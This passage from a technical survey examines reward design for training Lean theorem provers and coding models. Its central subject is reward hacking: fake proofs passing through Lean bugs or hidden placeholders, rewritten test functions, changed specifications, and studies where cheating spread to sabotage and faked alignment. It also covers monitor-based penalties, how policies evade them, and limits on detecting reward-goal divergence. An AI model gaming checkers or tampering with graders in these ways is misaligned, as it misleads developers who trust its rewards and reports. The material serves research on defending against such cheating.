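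A prover could also keep adding to its count of theorems without understanding more, by solving longer and longer arithmetic problems. Chen and Li therefore propose a second measure, the number of theorems within a few steps of something the prover already knows. If two provers each know six theorems, but one's are all in a single tightly linked cluster and the other's are spread over two clusters, the second prover has more new theorems within reach.

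Their improved conjecturer looks a few steps ahead and favours neighbours that lead to different parts of the graph. They prove that, on an idealised graph of large clusters, the conjecturer spreads between clusters faster than a random walk. This could discourage needless complication if cluttered variants of a theorem all lie close together. In practice, though, a developer would have to train another model to estimate the distances between theorems, and errors in that model could make a cluttered variant seem far from the original.

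Chen and Li acknowledge that their conjecturer doesn't adapt to the current prover and can't combine two theorems. For example, given that X implies Y and Y implies Z, it has no natural way to conjecture that X implies Z.

### Can usefulness or interest be measured?

The most direct way to measure a problem's usefulness is to train on it and see what improves. SOAR does this by training a copy of the solver on a group of invented problems, testing the copy on reference problems, and using the gain in accuracy as the group's reward. *CompassPlay* reports a rebuilt version of SOAR in which each step needed 16 extra training runs. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours, which is more than 200 steps of CompassPlay's own method took. All 64 problems in a group also shared one reward, so a worthless problem could get as much as the best one. Accuracy on coding tests ended below its starting value, but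 this was a single run that departed from the original recipe in five ways, so it isn't a fair test of the idea.

Even a perfect measurement of improvement depends on the reference problems. A conjecturer that can see them may copy them, as it did with the seeds, but one that can't may produce irrelevant problems, as in the SGS run without targets. SGS partly avoids this dilemma by showing the conjecturer only targets that the prover has never solved. An exact copy of such a target will usually have a solve rate of 0 and so get no reward, whereas a copy of a solved seed is always provable.

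Interestingness is harder to define than usefulness, because a new concept may matter for theorems that nobody has yet stated. Early systems for inventing mathematics used handwritten scoring rules. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, had a language model write the rules instead. Their environment, FERMAT, builds new concepts from old ones using fixed operations. For example, it can define "x divides y" from the relation x × z = y by requiring that some z satisfies it.

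The language model writes short Python programs that score how interesting each concept is, and these scores guide which concepts FERMAT develops next. Programs that lead to better discoveries become the starting point for new programs. In elementary number theory and finite fields, these programs led to more discoveries than the handwritten rules. People can also read the programs to see what they reward, which is much harder with a neural network.

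FERMAT defines "better discoveries" as concepts on a fixed list of well-known ones. It gives a reward of 1 for producing a concept on the list and 0 otherwise. A scoring program can't change the list, so it has no easy way to inflate its result. But this measure rewards rediscovery, so a concept that isn't on the list scores 0 even if it would have opened up a new field.

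## Can a policy be paid for a proof that does not exist?

Exploiting a weak statement still requires a valid proof, but a policy can sometimes earn a reward without one. The harness sets the reward by interpreting Lean's messages, so a mistake in the messages or in how the harness interprets them can turn a missing proof into a reward of 1. In 2025, Lean users found three published proofs that had passed a harness at DeepSeek even though the kernel had never checked them.

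### An error that Lean did not print

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train two provers, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. A proof received a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. They used Lean 4.9, released the previous July. The harness seems to have judged each proof by Lean's messages. In a forum thread started by Jiang (2025), *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a co-author of DeepSeek's previous prover said that the earlier harness had worked this way and that the new one should too.

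Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, worked out how the messages went missing:

1. The policy used a tactic that searches Lean's library for facts that might prove the goal. The tactic found none that finished the proof, so it filled the gap with the placeholder `sorry`.
2. Lean marks some placeholders as standing for an error it has already reported. The tactic used this mark without reporting an error.
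3. The same proof contained a second, unrelated error. Lean suppresses error messages that involve a marked placeholder, so it printed nothing.
4. The second error still stopped Lean from processing the theorem. Lean never recorded the theorem, never sent it to the kernel, and never reached the step that warns about placeholders.

The harness therefore received no error and no warning that the proof was incomplete, so it recorded a success. The kernel worked correctly. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, called this a user-interface bug rather than a soundness bug, because nobody could use the missing theorem to prove anything else. Morrison thought anyone who grades proofs automatically should confirm afterwards that the theorem exists.

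### How many proofs it affected

Within a day of the release, a reader noticed that the two proofs printed in the paper's appendix didn't seem to prove anything substantial. Both were for problems from PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. Another reader pointed out that one of the proofs ignored most of its assumptions.

The first person to recheck DeepSeek's published miniF2F proofs reported no issues, because that check relied on the same messages from the same version of Lean. Later checks looked for the theorem each proof should have produced, and only one of the 439 proofs had not produced one. A second proof failed on a laptop but passed on a computer with more memory. The fake proof was in the validation half of miniF2F, so the 88.9% that DeepSeek had reported for the test half was unaffected.

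Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three fake proofs, one from miniF2F and the two in the appendix. There could be more, because DeepSeek had not released its other PutnamBench proofs. The two in the appendix came from the 7-billion-parameter model, which had solved 13 problems that the larger model couldn't. Ren and colleagues presented this result under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning" and attributed it to the smaller model's frequent use of certain facts about the sizes of sets. Zhu found that those facts had caused the second error in at least one of the printed proofs, and suspected the same of the others.

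DeepSeek seems to have corrected its account since, as later researchers cite its report as the source for the exploit. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, a paper on a rival prover, credits DeepSeek's larger model with solving 47 PutnamBench problems instead of the original 49, but this fault may not explain the difference.

A change in Lean 4.13 had removed the original fault months before DeepSeek published its results. Zhu then found a related case in the current version, and the developers fixed it within days for version 4.20.

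### Had training reinforced it?

The evidence that training taught the model this trick is indirect. DeepSeek's previous prover had never used the search tactic, as far as its author had seen. In the new release, the smaller model often used the facts that set off the second error, while the larger one never did.

The training method would have reinforced a fake proof that passed. The policy attempted 32 proofs for each theorem, and if only one passed, GRPO gave it an advantage of +5.57, whether or not it was real. Ren and colleagues also restricted this stage to theorems that the model could already solve. If they used the same harness to select those theorems, they would have included some that the model had only appeared to solve.

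Only one of the 439 miniF2F proofs used the search tactic, although the trick could in principle have "proved" any theorem. Rute found this surprising. One forum user suggested that training had stopped before the trick became common. Another possible reason is that the prover could find valid proofs for most miniF2F problems, so it rarely needed the trick there. Settling the question would require counting the fake proofs at successive stages of training.

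### What a proof is allowed to assume

The kernel checks that a theorem follows from the axioms its proof uses, but it does not check the axioms themselves. Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms. The placeholder `sorry` is in effect another, which asserts whatever the proof needs at that point. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so an incomplete proof should be easy to detect.

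A policy that can add axioms can prove any statement. If a file contains the axiom that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, the kernel will accept a one-line proof of Goldbach's conjecture. The policy doesn't always have to add the axiom itself, as the 199 in ProverBench showed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore recommend banning axioms in the problem file and in every file it imports. Rute recalled that an earlier prover, Graph2Tac, had found an axiom that amounted to False, which its developers had not thought to check for.

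Compiled computation adds an axiom in a less obvious way. To check the theorem that exactly 11 numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors, Lean's kernel can work through the calculation according to its own rules, but this can be slow. Checking DeepSeek's proof of this theorem took minutes and about 17.8 gigabytes of memory. With the tactic `native_decide`, Lean instead compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it, and accepts the answer as an axiom.

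This is much faster, but the proof depends on Lean's whole compiler and on any hand-written code that Lean substitutes for a slower definition. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that errors in both have produced proofs of False. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a case from September in which a piece of text was empty according to Lean's ordinary evaluator but contained words according to the compiled code. That contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The developers merged a fix for the underlying memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days later.

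Most uses of compiled computation are probably harmless. The forum user GasStationManager found it in 11 of the miniF2F solutions published for Kimina-Prover. The one solution GasStationManager examined, with help from OpenAI's o3, used it only to count the members of a small set. A developer who bans the tactic will reject some correct proofs, though a policy can learn to prove many of the same theorems without it. If the developer allows it in training, the policy can earn a reward through any compiler bug it stumbles on.

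### An audit of proofs that had passed

In August 2026, Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, reported how often accepted proofs still depended on a placeholder. They ran three provers on four benchmarks with Lean 4.15 and listed the axioms behind every proof that their harness had accepted. For DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter prover on the 659 problems of PutnamBench, they found:

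| Method | Attempts per problem | Accepted | Removed by the audit | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Between 31% and 44% of the problems the prover seemed to have solved were not actually solved. With plain sampling, making four times as many attempts added one real solution and four fake ones.

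Tree search produced more fake proofs than plain sampling. It tries several plans for a proof and spends more attempts on plans whose proofs pass Lean, so it optimises against the harness even though the model doesn't change. But it also found more real proofs, and the share of fakes was higher than with plain sampling at 32 attempts and about the same at 128. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the fakes to the search. Each row of their results comes from a single run.

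The audit removed nothing from the other two provers' results on any benchmark (Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover), or from the DeepSeek prover's results on the miniF2F test set. *ProofGate*, an audit of 635 published miniF2F proofs by DeepSeek's and Kimina's provers, found no placeholders and no added axioms other than those for compiled computation.

The contrast between the two benchmarks fits the earlier calculation, in which a rare loophole accounted for most of the rewards on a hard task but few on an easy one. The DeepSeek prover finds genuine proofs for about three quarters of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts at each, but for only 9 of the 659 PutnamBench problems.

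Lean 4.15 no longer has the original fault, so these fakes must have passed for a different reason. That version records the theorem and warns that it uses a placeholder. Vamshi and Yang report that the proofs compiled and passed a standard scan for the word `sorry`. A scan of the proof's text would miss a placeholder inserted by a tactic, because the word never appears there. Their harness used the Kimina Lean Server. A year earlier, one of that server's developers had reported that it correctly classed one of DeepSeek's fake proofs as incomplete, so the weak point may have been how the harness used the server's output.

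The models were frozen, so the study can't show what happened during training. However, only one of the three provers had the habit, and the habit continued after the fault that first made it succeed was gone. Something in that prover's training probably caused the habit.

### Five defences

Using a patched version of Lean is the first step, but it removes only known faults. A newer version can also reject sound proofs, as it did at EPFL. When a forum user moved DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs from version 4.9 to 4.19, Lean rejected 73 of them, mostly because the library had renamed theorems.

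**A list of permitted axioms** catches placeholders, added axioms and compiled computation with a single check. The harness uses Lean to list the axioms the theorem depends on, and rejects the proof if any is not one of the three standard axioms. It must also reject the proof if Lean reports that the theorem does not exist. This rule would have exposed the fakes of 2025.

The listing command itself had a fault in version 4.19, where it could report that a theorem depended on no axioms even though the proof contained a placeholder. Lean printed an error in those cases, so a harness that checked the messages as well as the axioms would have caught both faults.

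Comparing the proved statement with the original confirms that the policy proved the theorem it was given. One forum user wrote a file that changed the meaning of the square-root symbol and then "proved" that √2 = 2. The proof was valid, used no forbidden axiom and looked correct to a reader. SafeVerify, a tool that compares the compiled theorem with a trusted version, rejected it because the two statements differed.

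**Replay in a separate kernel** takes the finished proof out of the session that produced it and checks every step again. This protects against a submission that tampers with Lean's record of what it has proved. A replay program can only check theorems that are in the file, however, and lean4checker, the standard one, found nothing wrong with the 2025 fakes because there was nothing to replay. The forum users ran several checks on them in Lean 4.9:

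| Check | Result for a fake proof |
|---|---|
| Build the file and read the messages | No error |
| Replay with lean4checker | No error |
| List the axioms | Lean doesn't know the theorem |
| Compare with the trusted statement | Theorem missing from the submission |

One of the tools that made the last comparison was a program by Rob Lewis for grading students' homework.

**Isolating the harness** matters because a Lean file is also a program that can run commands on the computer while Lean processes it, so in principle a submission could change the software that grades it. Zhu thought this very unlikely because nothing in the training data would suggest it. Another user replied that a model could start by calling an outside program for an innocent calculation and progress from there to tampering with the grader. Nobody in the discussion had seen a prover do this. A developer can prevent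 it by compiling each submission where it has no access to the grading software, and by having a separate program read only the finished proof.

Comparator, the tool that compares a submission with a trusted statement, combines several of these defences and disallows `native_decide`. Lean's evaluation leaderboard uses Comparator, including for tasks where the submission must supply a definition. Lean's *def-hole minimal example* requires a natural number called foo and a proof that foo equals 37. In tasks like this, the theorem has to constrain the definition enough that the policy cannot supply a worthless one.

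Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the 2025 fault among the problems that Comparator doesn't address. This is hard to reconcile with how Comparator works, because the fault left no theorem to compare. SafeVerify and the homework grader both rejected the fake proofs for that reason.

### Is stricter checking enough?

Lean users disagreed about this in a May 2025 thread titled *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025). GasStationManager, who started the thread, argued that every checker has flaws, that a policy that explores enough will find them, and that training then rewards the policy for exploiting them. Developers would not notice, because a fake proof looks the same as a real one in the training statistics.

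Rute questioned whether there must always be another bug. If acceptance depends only on a small kernel, a short list of axioms and a comparison of statements, experts can inspect all of that code, and independent kernels can cross-check it. Rute expected problems like DeepSeek's to become rare once everyone used such a tool.

Rute and GasStationManager both wanted stricter checks, but at different stages. Rute proposed a fast checker for training and a slower, more rigorous one for published results and occasional tests of the fast one. GasStationManager had earlier recommended using the safest possible check during training, even though it is slower. Ammanamanchi and colleagues take the same view. A rigorous check at the end will remove fake proofs from the score, but by then thousands of updates may have reinforced them in the policy.

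GasStationManager also suggested mixing some false statements into the training set, because a "proof" of one would reveal a fault in the checker. Rute doubted that a language model would seriously try to prove a statement it could see was false, so the statements would have to be less obviously false.

Another suggestion was to have a language model read the proofs. GasStationManager gave the fake miniF2F proof to o3 and Claude Opus 4, and both identified the step that proved nothing. But both also rejected DeepSeek's correct proof about numbers with three divisors, because they couldn't follow its tactics. Such a model could flag proofs for closer review, but using it in the reward would penalize correct proofs.

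### Programs that interfere with their own tests

Programming tasks often give a policy more to interfere with, because its program may run alongside the tests that judge it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment for studying this, with about 750 programming problems and 26 types of flaw. Each type has its own exploitable checker, and a secure checker shows whether the program really works. In one type, the exploitable checker computes the expected answers from data that the submitted program can change.

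Reinforcement learning mostly did not produce the cheating the researchers expected. They trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in many set-ups, and the models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the two checkers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Much of that gap came from programs that were honest attempts but had bugs the weaker tests missed.

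They then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, and Qwen less than 5%. The two models were about equally able to cheat, but the same examples had made GPT-OSS much more inclined to.

A model's earlier training may therefore determine whether it uses a loophole it can find. This could help explain why Khalifa and colleagues saw policies learn to overwrite their own tests while EleutherAI struggled to produce anything similar. It also fits the audit on PutnamBench, where the DeepSeek prover produced fake proofs and two provers of similar size produced none.

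### Does the habit spread?

In EleutherAI's experiment, cheating spread from one kind of exploit to others. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) shows that learning to cheat can also lead to other kinds of bad behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake agreement with its developers' aims and attempt sabotage. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but did not develop the other bad behaviour.

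Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader favored, so reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more inclined to satisfy whatever sets its reward.

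Both studies used general-purpose models, which can cheat in many settings once they have learned the habit. A specialised prover writes little except Lean, and the DeepSeek prover's habit hardly transferred even to other subjects. On a set of 200 physics theorems, it produced the suspicious pattern for only one, and none of the attempts with that pattern compiled. Vamshi and Yang think it knew too little physics to use the trick successfully. The two studies apply more directly to general-purpose models that learn to write Lean proofs alongside many other tasks.

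## How should several checks be combined into one reward?

GRPO needs a single reward for each output, but a careful harness produces several check results. Lean may accept a statement that a judge finds unfaithful, and a proof may compile but depend on a forbidden axiom. The developer has to decide whether passing one check can make up for failing another, how much credit a near miss deserves, and what to do with an output that looks like cheating.

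### Adding scores or requiring every pass

Suppose a policy translates problems into Lean and the harness runs three checks on each translation. Lean tests whether it is well formed, a prover tries to prove it, and a language model judges whether it matches the problem. The statement `True` passes the first two checks every time and fails the third.

An honest attempt at a hard problem is riskier. Suppose 60% of such attempts are well formed. Of those, the prover proves 50%, the judge accepts 80%, and 40% pass both.

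| Output | One point per check | 1 point only if all three pass |
|---|---|---|
| `True` | 2 | 0 |
| Honest attempt, on average | 0.6 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.8) = 1.38 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |

If the harness adds the scores, training favours `True`. If it requires every pass, `True` earns nothing and only honest attempts can gain.

Giving the judge's verdict more weight can fix the sum, but the weight needed depends on how good the policy is. In this example it has to be above about 2.3, but if only 30% of honest attempts were well formed, it would have to be above 6.5. Multiplying the scores avoids this problem, because a zero on any check makes the whole reward zero. The self-play reward, for example, multiplies a problem's difficulty by the Guide's score.

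A sum can also be safe if its penalties are large enough. Ma and colleagues start with the share of proof obligations that a program meets. They subtract 1 if the policy changed the specification and 3 if it made the verifier assume something it should have proved, and they add 2 for a complete and honest proof. The possible scores then fall into separate ranges:

- a complete proof of the original specification scores 2 to 3;
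- an honest partial proof scores 0 to 1;
- a program with a changed specification scores −1 to 0;
- submitting nothing scores −1.5;
- a proof that assumes its conclusion scores −2 or less.

Partial credit can never make a cheating program score higher than an honest one. The researchers also fix the number of obligations before the policy starts work. Otherwise, the policy could raise the share of obligations met by adding trivially true loop invariants.

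### What a strict rule costs

When work has to pass every check, one mistaken check is enough to reject good work. If three independent checks each reject 10% of good work, all three accept only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of it, so together they reject about 27%. The table also assumes that each check accepts 20% of wrong work. It gives Youden's index, J, which sets the strength of the training signal when errors are random.

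| Rule | Good work rejected | Wrong work accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 20% | 0.70 |
| All three must pass | 27.1% | 0.8% | 0.72 |
| Two of three must pass | 2.8% | 10.4% | 0.87 |

Against random errors, the strict rule is hardly better than a single check, and a majority vote is better than both. But a majority vote makes sense only when the checks test the same requirement, as three judges of faithfulness would. When the checks test different requirements, an output has to pass all of them. In the translation example, `True` passes two of the three checks, so a majority vote would give it the full reward.

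The figures also depend on the checks being independent. The total loss of good work is 10% if all three checks reject the same 10%, and 30% if their mistakes never overlap. The 0.8% figure for wrong work is probably too low once training starts, because the policy earns a reward for any wrong output that passes all three checks. Judges built on similar language models are likely to miss some of the same errors.

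### Requiring both Lean and a judge

*ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to translate mathematics into Lean, using a reward that requires every check to pass. The model writes a Lean statement, criticises it, and rewrites it until it finds no more faults. The final statement earns 1 if Lean accepts it and a judge finds it consistent with the problem, and 0 otherwise. This rule prevents the failures seen in FormaRL's runs with only one of these checks, which produced `False` or copied English.

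The criticism earns its own reward. A second judge gives each critique 1 if it describes the draft correctly and 0 if it invents a fault, misses one, or approves a bad draft. Without this reward, the researchers expected the model to drift into empty criticism. Each round of drafting and criticism then receives

G_t = r_t + γ × G_{t+1}, cut off at 0 and 1

where r_t is the reward for that round's critique, γ is a discount of at most 1, and G_{t+1} is the value of what comes after it. Without the cut-off, the policy could collect more reward by adding rounds. With it, an accurate critique already earns the maximum for its round, even if the draft was bad and the final statement fails. The policy therefore has little reason to get early drafts right, although the final statement still has to pass both checks.

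ReForm scored an average of 22.6 percentage points above the strongest earlier systems on four benchmarks. These scores also come from language-model judges, so Chen and colleagues had experts label 859 statements to test such judges. Frontier models were right up to 85.8% of the time. The experts also found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written statements in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet. Also requiring Lean to accept a statement can't make up for a judge's mistakes about its meaning.

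### Partial credit when nothing passes

Under a stricter rule, it is more common for every attempt in a group to fail, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan et al., 2026) measures how often this happens when models write Lean specifications for programming problems. Each specification states what counts as a correct answer and includes a version of that condition that can be run on test cases. To pass, a specification has to compile, give the right result on the tests and satisfy several language-model judges.

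After fine-tuning on examples, a model with 9 billion parameters passed 10.1% of test problems on its first attempt, and one with 27 billion passed 18.7%. During reinforcement learning, each model made a group of 16 attempts at each task. All 16 failed in 47% of the smaller model's groups and 37% of the larger model's, so an all-or-nothing reward would have given no signal for those groups. If every problem were equally hard, a model with a 10.1% success rate would fail all 16 attempts only 18% of the time. The actual share is higher because successes cluster on easier problems.

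The researchers therefore gave each output a reward that depends on the first stage it fails:

| First stage failed | Reward |
|---|---|
| Format | 0 |
| Compilation | 0.1 |
| Running the tests | 0.2 |
| Leaving the given tests unaltered | 0.1 |
| Stating a condition instead of repeating an algorithm | 0.1 |
| Overall quality, according to a judge | 0.4 |
| None | 1 |

With these values, rewards differed within 86.2% of the smaller model's groups without a pass and 87.9% of the larger model's.

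A specification that passes its tests but merely repeats an algorithm for computing the answer earns less than one that fails them. Wang, Yuan and colleagues set the reward for such specifications at 0.1 after recalculating the advantages of past outputs under different values. At 0.3, these specifications would have scored above average in groups where no output passed every check, so training would have encouraged them. At 0.1, their average advantage was always negative.

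Partial credit is especially risky under GRPO. In the Dafny thesis, dividing by the group's standard deviation turned a reward of 0.1 for building into an advantage of +1. Wang, Yuan and colleagues instead divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which can keep small differences in reward from producing large advantages. Suppose half of a group scores 0.1 and the other half 0.2. GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, but dividing by a batch standard deviation of 0.4 gives −0.125 and +0.125.

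Every stage that earns credit is also a new target, and the researchers had to close a series of shortcuts:

- A test such as `#guard true` passes without testing anything. A test therefore counts only if it uses something the policy defined, and too few such tests reduces the reward to 0.1.
- An output can treat the test inputs as special cases, define an awkward test value as invalid input, or copy the expected answers. All of these earn 0.
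- An output can change a test so that its own wrong answer passes. This earns 0.1.
- Placeholders, added axioms and `native_decide` can make unfinished work compile. The harness counts them as compilation failures.
- In repair tasks, handing back the faulty output unchanged would keep the credit it had already earned. This earns 0.

The judges were also essential. When the researchers trained the smaller model without them, the share of specifications that just repeated an algorithm grew from 1.9% at step 50 to 58.8% at step 150. At step 150, the reward without judges accepted 84.7% of training outputs, but only 20.0% of first attempts on test problems met the full criteria, down from 35.8% at step 100. With the full reward, first-attempt success reached 58.6% for the smaller model and 65.7% for the larger one. Two of the researchers read 100 accepted specifications and found 90 of them correct.

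### Does partial credit fade?

The same models also learned to write programs, and a correct but slow program earned 0.5. In a group of 16 attempts, that reward is above average only while fewer than two attempts earn the full reward. In the larger model, slow programs rose from 14.5% of correct programs to 67.4%, then fell to 0.4% by the end of training. The smaller model found fast programs less often, and 30.4% of its correct programs were still slow at the end. Partial credit has less effect if the policy learns to earn the full reward, but it can keep a weaker policy from improving.

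AuXSpec shows that staging restored differences in reward, but not how much the policy learned from them, because it doesn't include a training run with an all-or-nothing reward. Ma and colleagues compared a graded reward with a pass-or-fail one. The graded reward did far better when the policy wrote both program and proof, but only slightly better (76.7% against 75.2%) when the policy added missing annotations to a correct program. The untrained policy succeeded about two thirds of the time on both tasks, so a shortage of successes can't be the whole explanation.

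A developer can also avoid groups in which every attempt fails by choosing easier tasks. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept only theorems that their prover proved in one to four of eight trial attempts, then made 24 attempts at each theorem in training. At a success rate of one in eight, all 24 attempts fail only about 4% of the time. This method needs no partial credit, so there are no intermediate stages to exploit. But it left just 3,800 theorems for one prover and 1,700 for another, and it excluded the hardest ones.

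### Extra rewards for proof style

Ji and colleagues also tested whether a prover improves if good style earns something on top of success. They tried three bonuses, which only accepted proofs could earn. The first depended on the number of tactics, the second on how powerful the tactics were, and the third on how many open goals each tactic closed. They measured the share of the miniF2F test problems that a 7-billion-parameter prover solved within 32 attempts:

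| Reward in training | Solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 63.1% |
| Pass or fail | 68.4% |
| With bonus for number of tactics | 69.2% |
| With bonus for powerful tactics | 68.0% |
| With bonus for closing goals | 67.2% |

The test set has 244 problems, so the first bonus led to two more solved problems, the second to one fewer and the third to three fewer. Differences this small could easily be chance. The one apparent gain is also hard to interpret, because Ji and colleagues wanted to encourage short proofs, but their printed formula adds the number of tactics to the reward, which would favour long ones.

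The bonuses all carry risks, and none has a clear benefit. Each is another proxy, and a bonus for powerful tactics may encourage the long searches that cause timeouts.

### What to do with a suspect output

Some checks test for cheating instead of correctness. When one of them flags an output, the developer can cancel the output's reward, make it negative, or exclude the output from the update. A 2025 benchmark, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, provides evidence on all three.

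In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B solved programming problems. A program earned 0.5 for correct formatting and another 3 for passing the tests. The harness ran the tests by calling a function, `run_tests`, which the model's program could replace with one that always passed. With no countermeasure, the model discovered this within about 100 steps, and after training it cheated in 79% of its attempts.

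The researchers subtracted 3 from every flagged output, which cancels what a cheating program gained. It then keeps 0.5, the same as an honest program that fails. If the detector catches 90% of cheating, though, a cheating program still earns more on average:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

One of the runs went wrong in this way. A penalty of 4 would have brought the average down to −0.1. In general, if successful cheating gains R and the detector catches a share c of cheating, the penalty must exceed R/c to make cheating worse than honest failure. Here that threshold is 3.3 for a detector that catches 90% and 6 for one that catches half. The larger the penalty, the more an honest program loses when the detector flags it by mistake.

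Exclusion makes these mistakes less harmful, but it doesn't discourage cheating. The only cheating programs left in the update are those the detector missed, and they all get the full reward. Even with a perfect detector, cheating rose to 0.9% under exclusion, compared with about 0% under the penalty. The researchers think that excluding the cheating programs left related habits in place, such as writing a replacement test function alongside a correct solution.

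The gap widened with inaccurate detectors. Across all of them, cheating rose above 20% in four runs with exclusion and in one of an equal number with penalties. Some of the details are surprising:

- A detector that read the model's internal activations was right only about 80% of the time during training, yet its penalty kept cheating at 0%.
- An artificial detector with 90% accuracy did worse. With the penalty, cheating averaged 15%, and one run in three learned to cheat.
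- A language-model judge was right only about half the time, but it caught 85% to 95% of the cheating. Its penalty still gave some protection, while two of the three runs with exclusion learned to cheat.

Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a detector will prevent cheating. However, the judge's many false alarms hurt the model's programming performance. At equal accuracy, exclusion preserved about 2.3 percentage points more of that performance than penalties did. These comparisons are only rough because each setting had three runs and results varied widely between them.

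A follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), describes another side effect of exclusion. When a group has few outputs left, its advantages can become erratic. If only two attempts remain, one a missed cheat and the other an honest failure, the cheat gets an advantage of +1 and the failure gets −1. The follow-up also found that detectors suppress cheating better when they give the policy more information to learn from, but that policies evade these detectors more often.

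For a Lean prover, the reward for a failed check should depend on how reliably the check catches cheating. Checking a proof against a list of permitted axioms catches forbidden ones almost every time, so a reward of 0 is enough to make cheating pointless. If a judge misses some cheating, the reward for the cheating it does catch should be negative, as long as false alarms are rare enough for the policy to keep learning.

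### A reward for a Lean prover

The following function combines these choices for a prover that works on fixed theorems. `LIMIT` is a number of heartbeats, such as Lean's default.

```
def reward(task, proof):
1   file = task.statement + proof
2   if has_banned_text(proof): return 0
3   result = run_lean(file, LIMIT)
4   if result == UNDECIDED: result = run_lean(file, 4 * LIMIT)
5   if result == UNDECIDED: return EXCLUDE
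6   if result == REJECTED: return 0
7   return replay(file, task)    # 1, 0 or EXCLUDE
```

`run_lean` accepts a proof only if Lean finishes normally and the theorem exists afterwards. If Lean crashes or reaches either its step limit or a generous wall-clock limit, the result is undecided. `replay` runs in a separate process that the submission can't reach. It compares the proved theorem with the trusted statement, checks its axioms against the permitted list, and has the kernel recheck every step.

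| Line | Error it removes | Error it may add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed statement | The policy proves an easier theorem | The policy can't correct a faulty statement |
| 2. Cheap text screen | Obvious placeholders and added axioms take up Lean's time | A correct proof fails because a comment contains a banned word |
| 3. Step limit | The verdict depends on how busy the machine is | Correct proofs that need more steps remain undecided |
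| 4. One retry | Many slow but correct proofs go unrewarded | Training waits for proofs that never finish |
| 5. Separate outcome for timeouts | A correct proof counts as a failure | The policy learns to stall instead of failing |
| 6. Rejection | Invalid proofs earn a reward | A sound proof fails because the library renamed a fact |
| 7. Replay | A missing theorem or hidden placeholder earns a reward | Correct proofs that use compiled computation earn nothing |

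The screen in line 2 should also reject any attempt to change the step limit, because a policy could otherwise turn the limit off in its proof. The retry in line 4 needs a higher limit because retrying with the same one would normally give the same result.

Most of the extra checking either applies to a minority of proofs or takes less work than finding a proof. In the EPFL sample, only 3.5% of attempts would have needed the retry. About 62% were valid, so the replay would run on roughly 630 proofs in each batch of 1,024.

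Suppose Lean accepts two of eight attempts, rejects five, and returns no verdict on one even after the retry. With that attempt excluded, each accepted proof gets an advantage of +1.58 and each rejected proof gets −0.63. If the undecided attempt had counted as a failure, it would have received −0.58, even if its proof was correct.

Line 5 is the most likely to need changing during training. If undecided attempts become more common, the developer can return 0 there instead. A slow correct proof then gets 0 unless it finishes within four times the limit on the retry.

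## How can developers tell that the reward has come apart from the goal?

Even a harness with all of these checks can reward work that fails the intended goal. In September 2026, Moya and colleagues proved that developers cannot determine how often this happens by analyzing the training record alone, meaning the tasks, outputs, verdicts and rewards that the software has logged.

### Two worlds with the same record

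One policy learned to return 0 for a packing problem because the specification asked only for a number that was at least 0. The program is correct if the designers wanted any such number, but worthless if they wanted the packing problem solved. The training record is the same in both cases, so developers cannot tell from it alone whether the reward matches the goal.

The proof makes this precise by comparing two worlds. In world A every accepted output is correct, and in world B some accepted outputs are wrong. Both worlds have the same tasks, checker, starting policy and training algorithm, and the same random choices. The checker doesn't change, and neither the training software nor the monitor learns anything about correctness except through its verdicts. The argument then takes five steps:

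1. Before training, the two records are identical.
2. Suppose they are still identical after some number of steps. The two policies are then the same, so they receive the same task and write the same output.
3. The checker gives that output the same verdict in both worlds, so the update is the same and the records still match.
4. The records therefore match throughout training, and a monitor that reads only the record reaches the same conclusion in both worlds.
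5. If it raises an alarm, the alarm is false in world A. If it stays silent, it misses the errors in world B.

A monitor that makes random choices does no better. If it raises the alarm 90% of the time in world B, it also does so 90% of the time in world A. More detailed logs don't help either, because the proof holds even if the record includes every probability and gradient.

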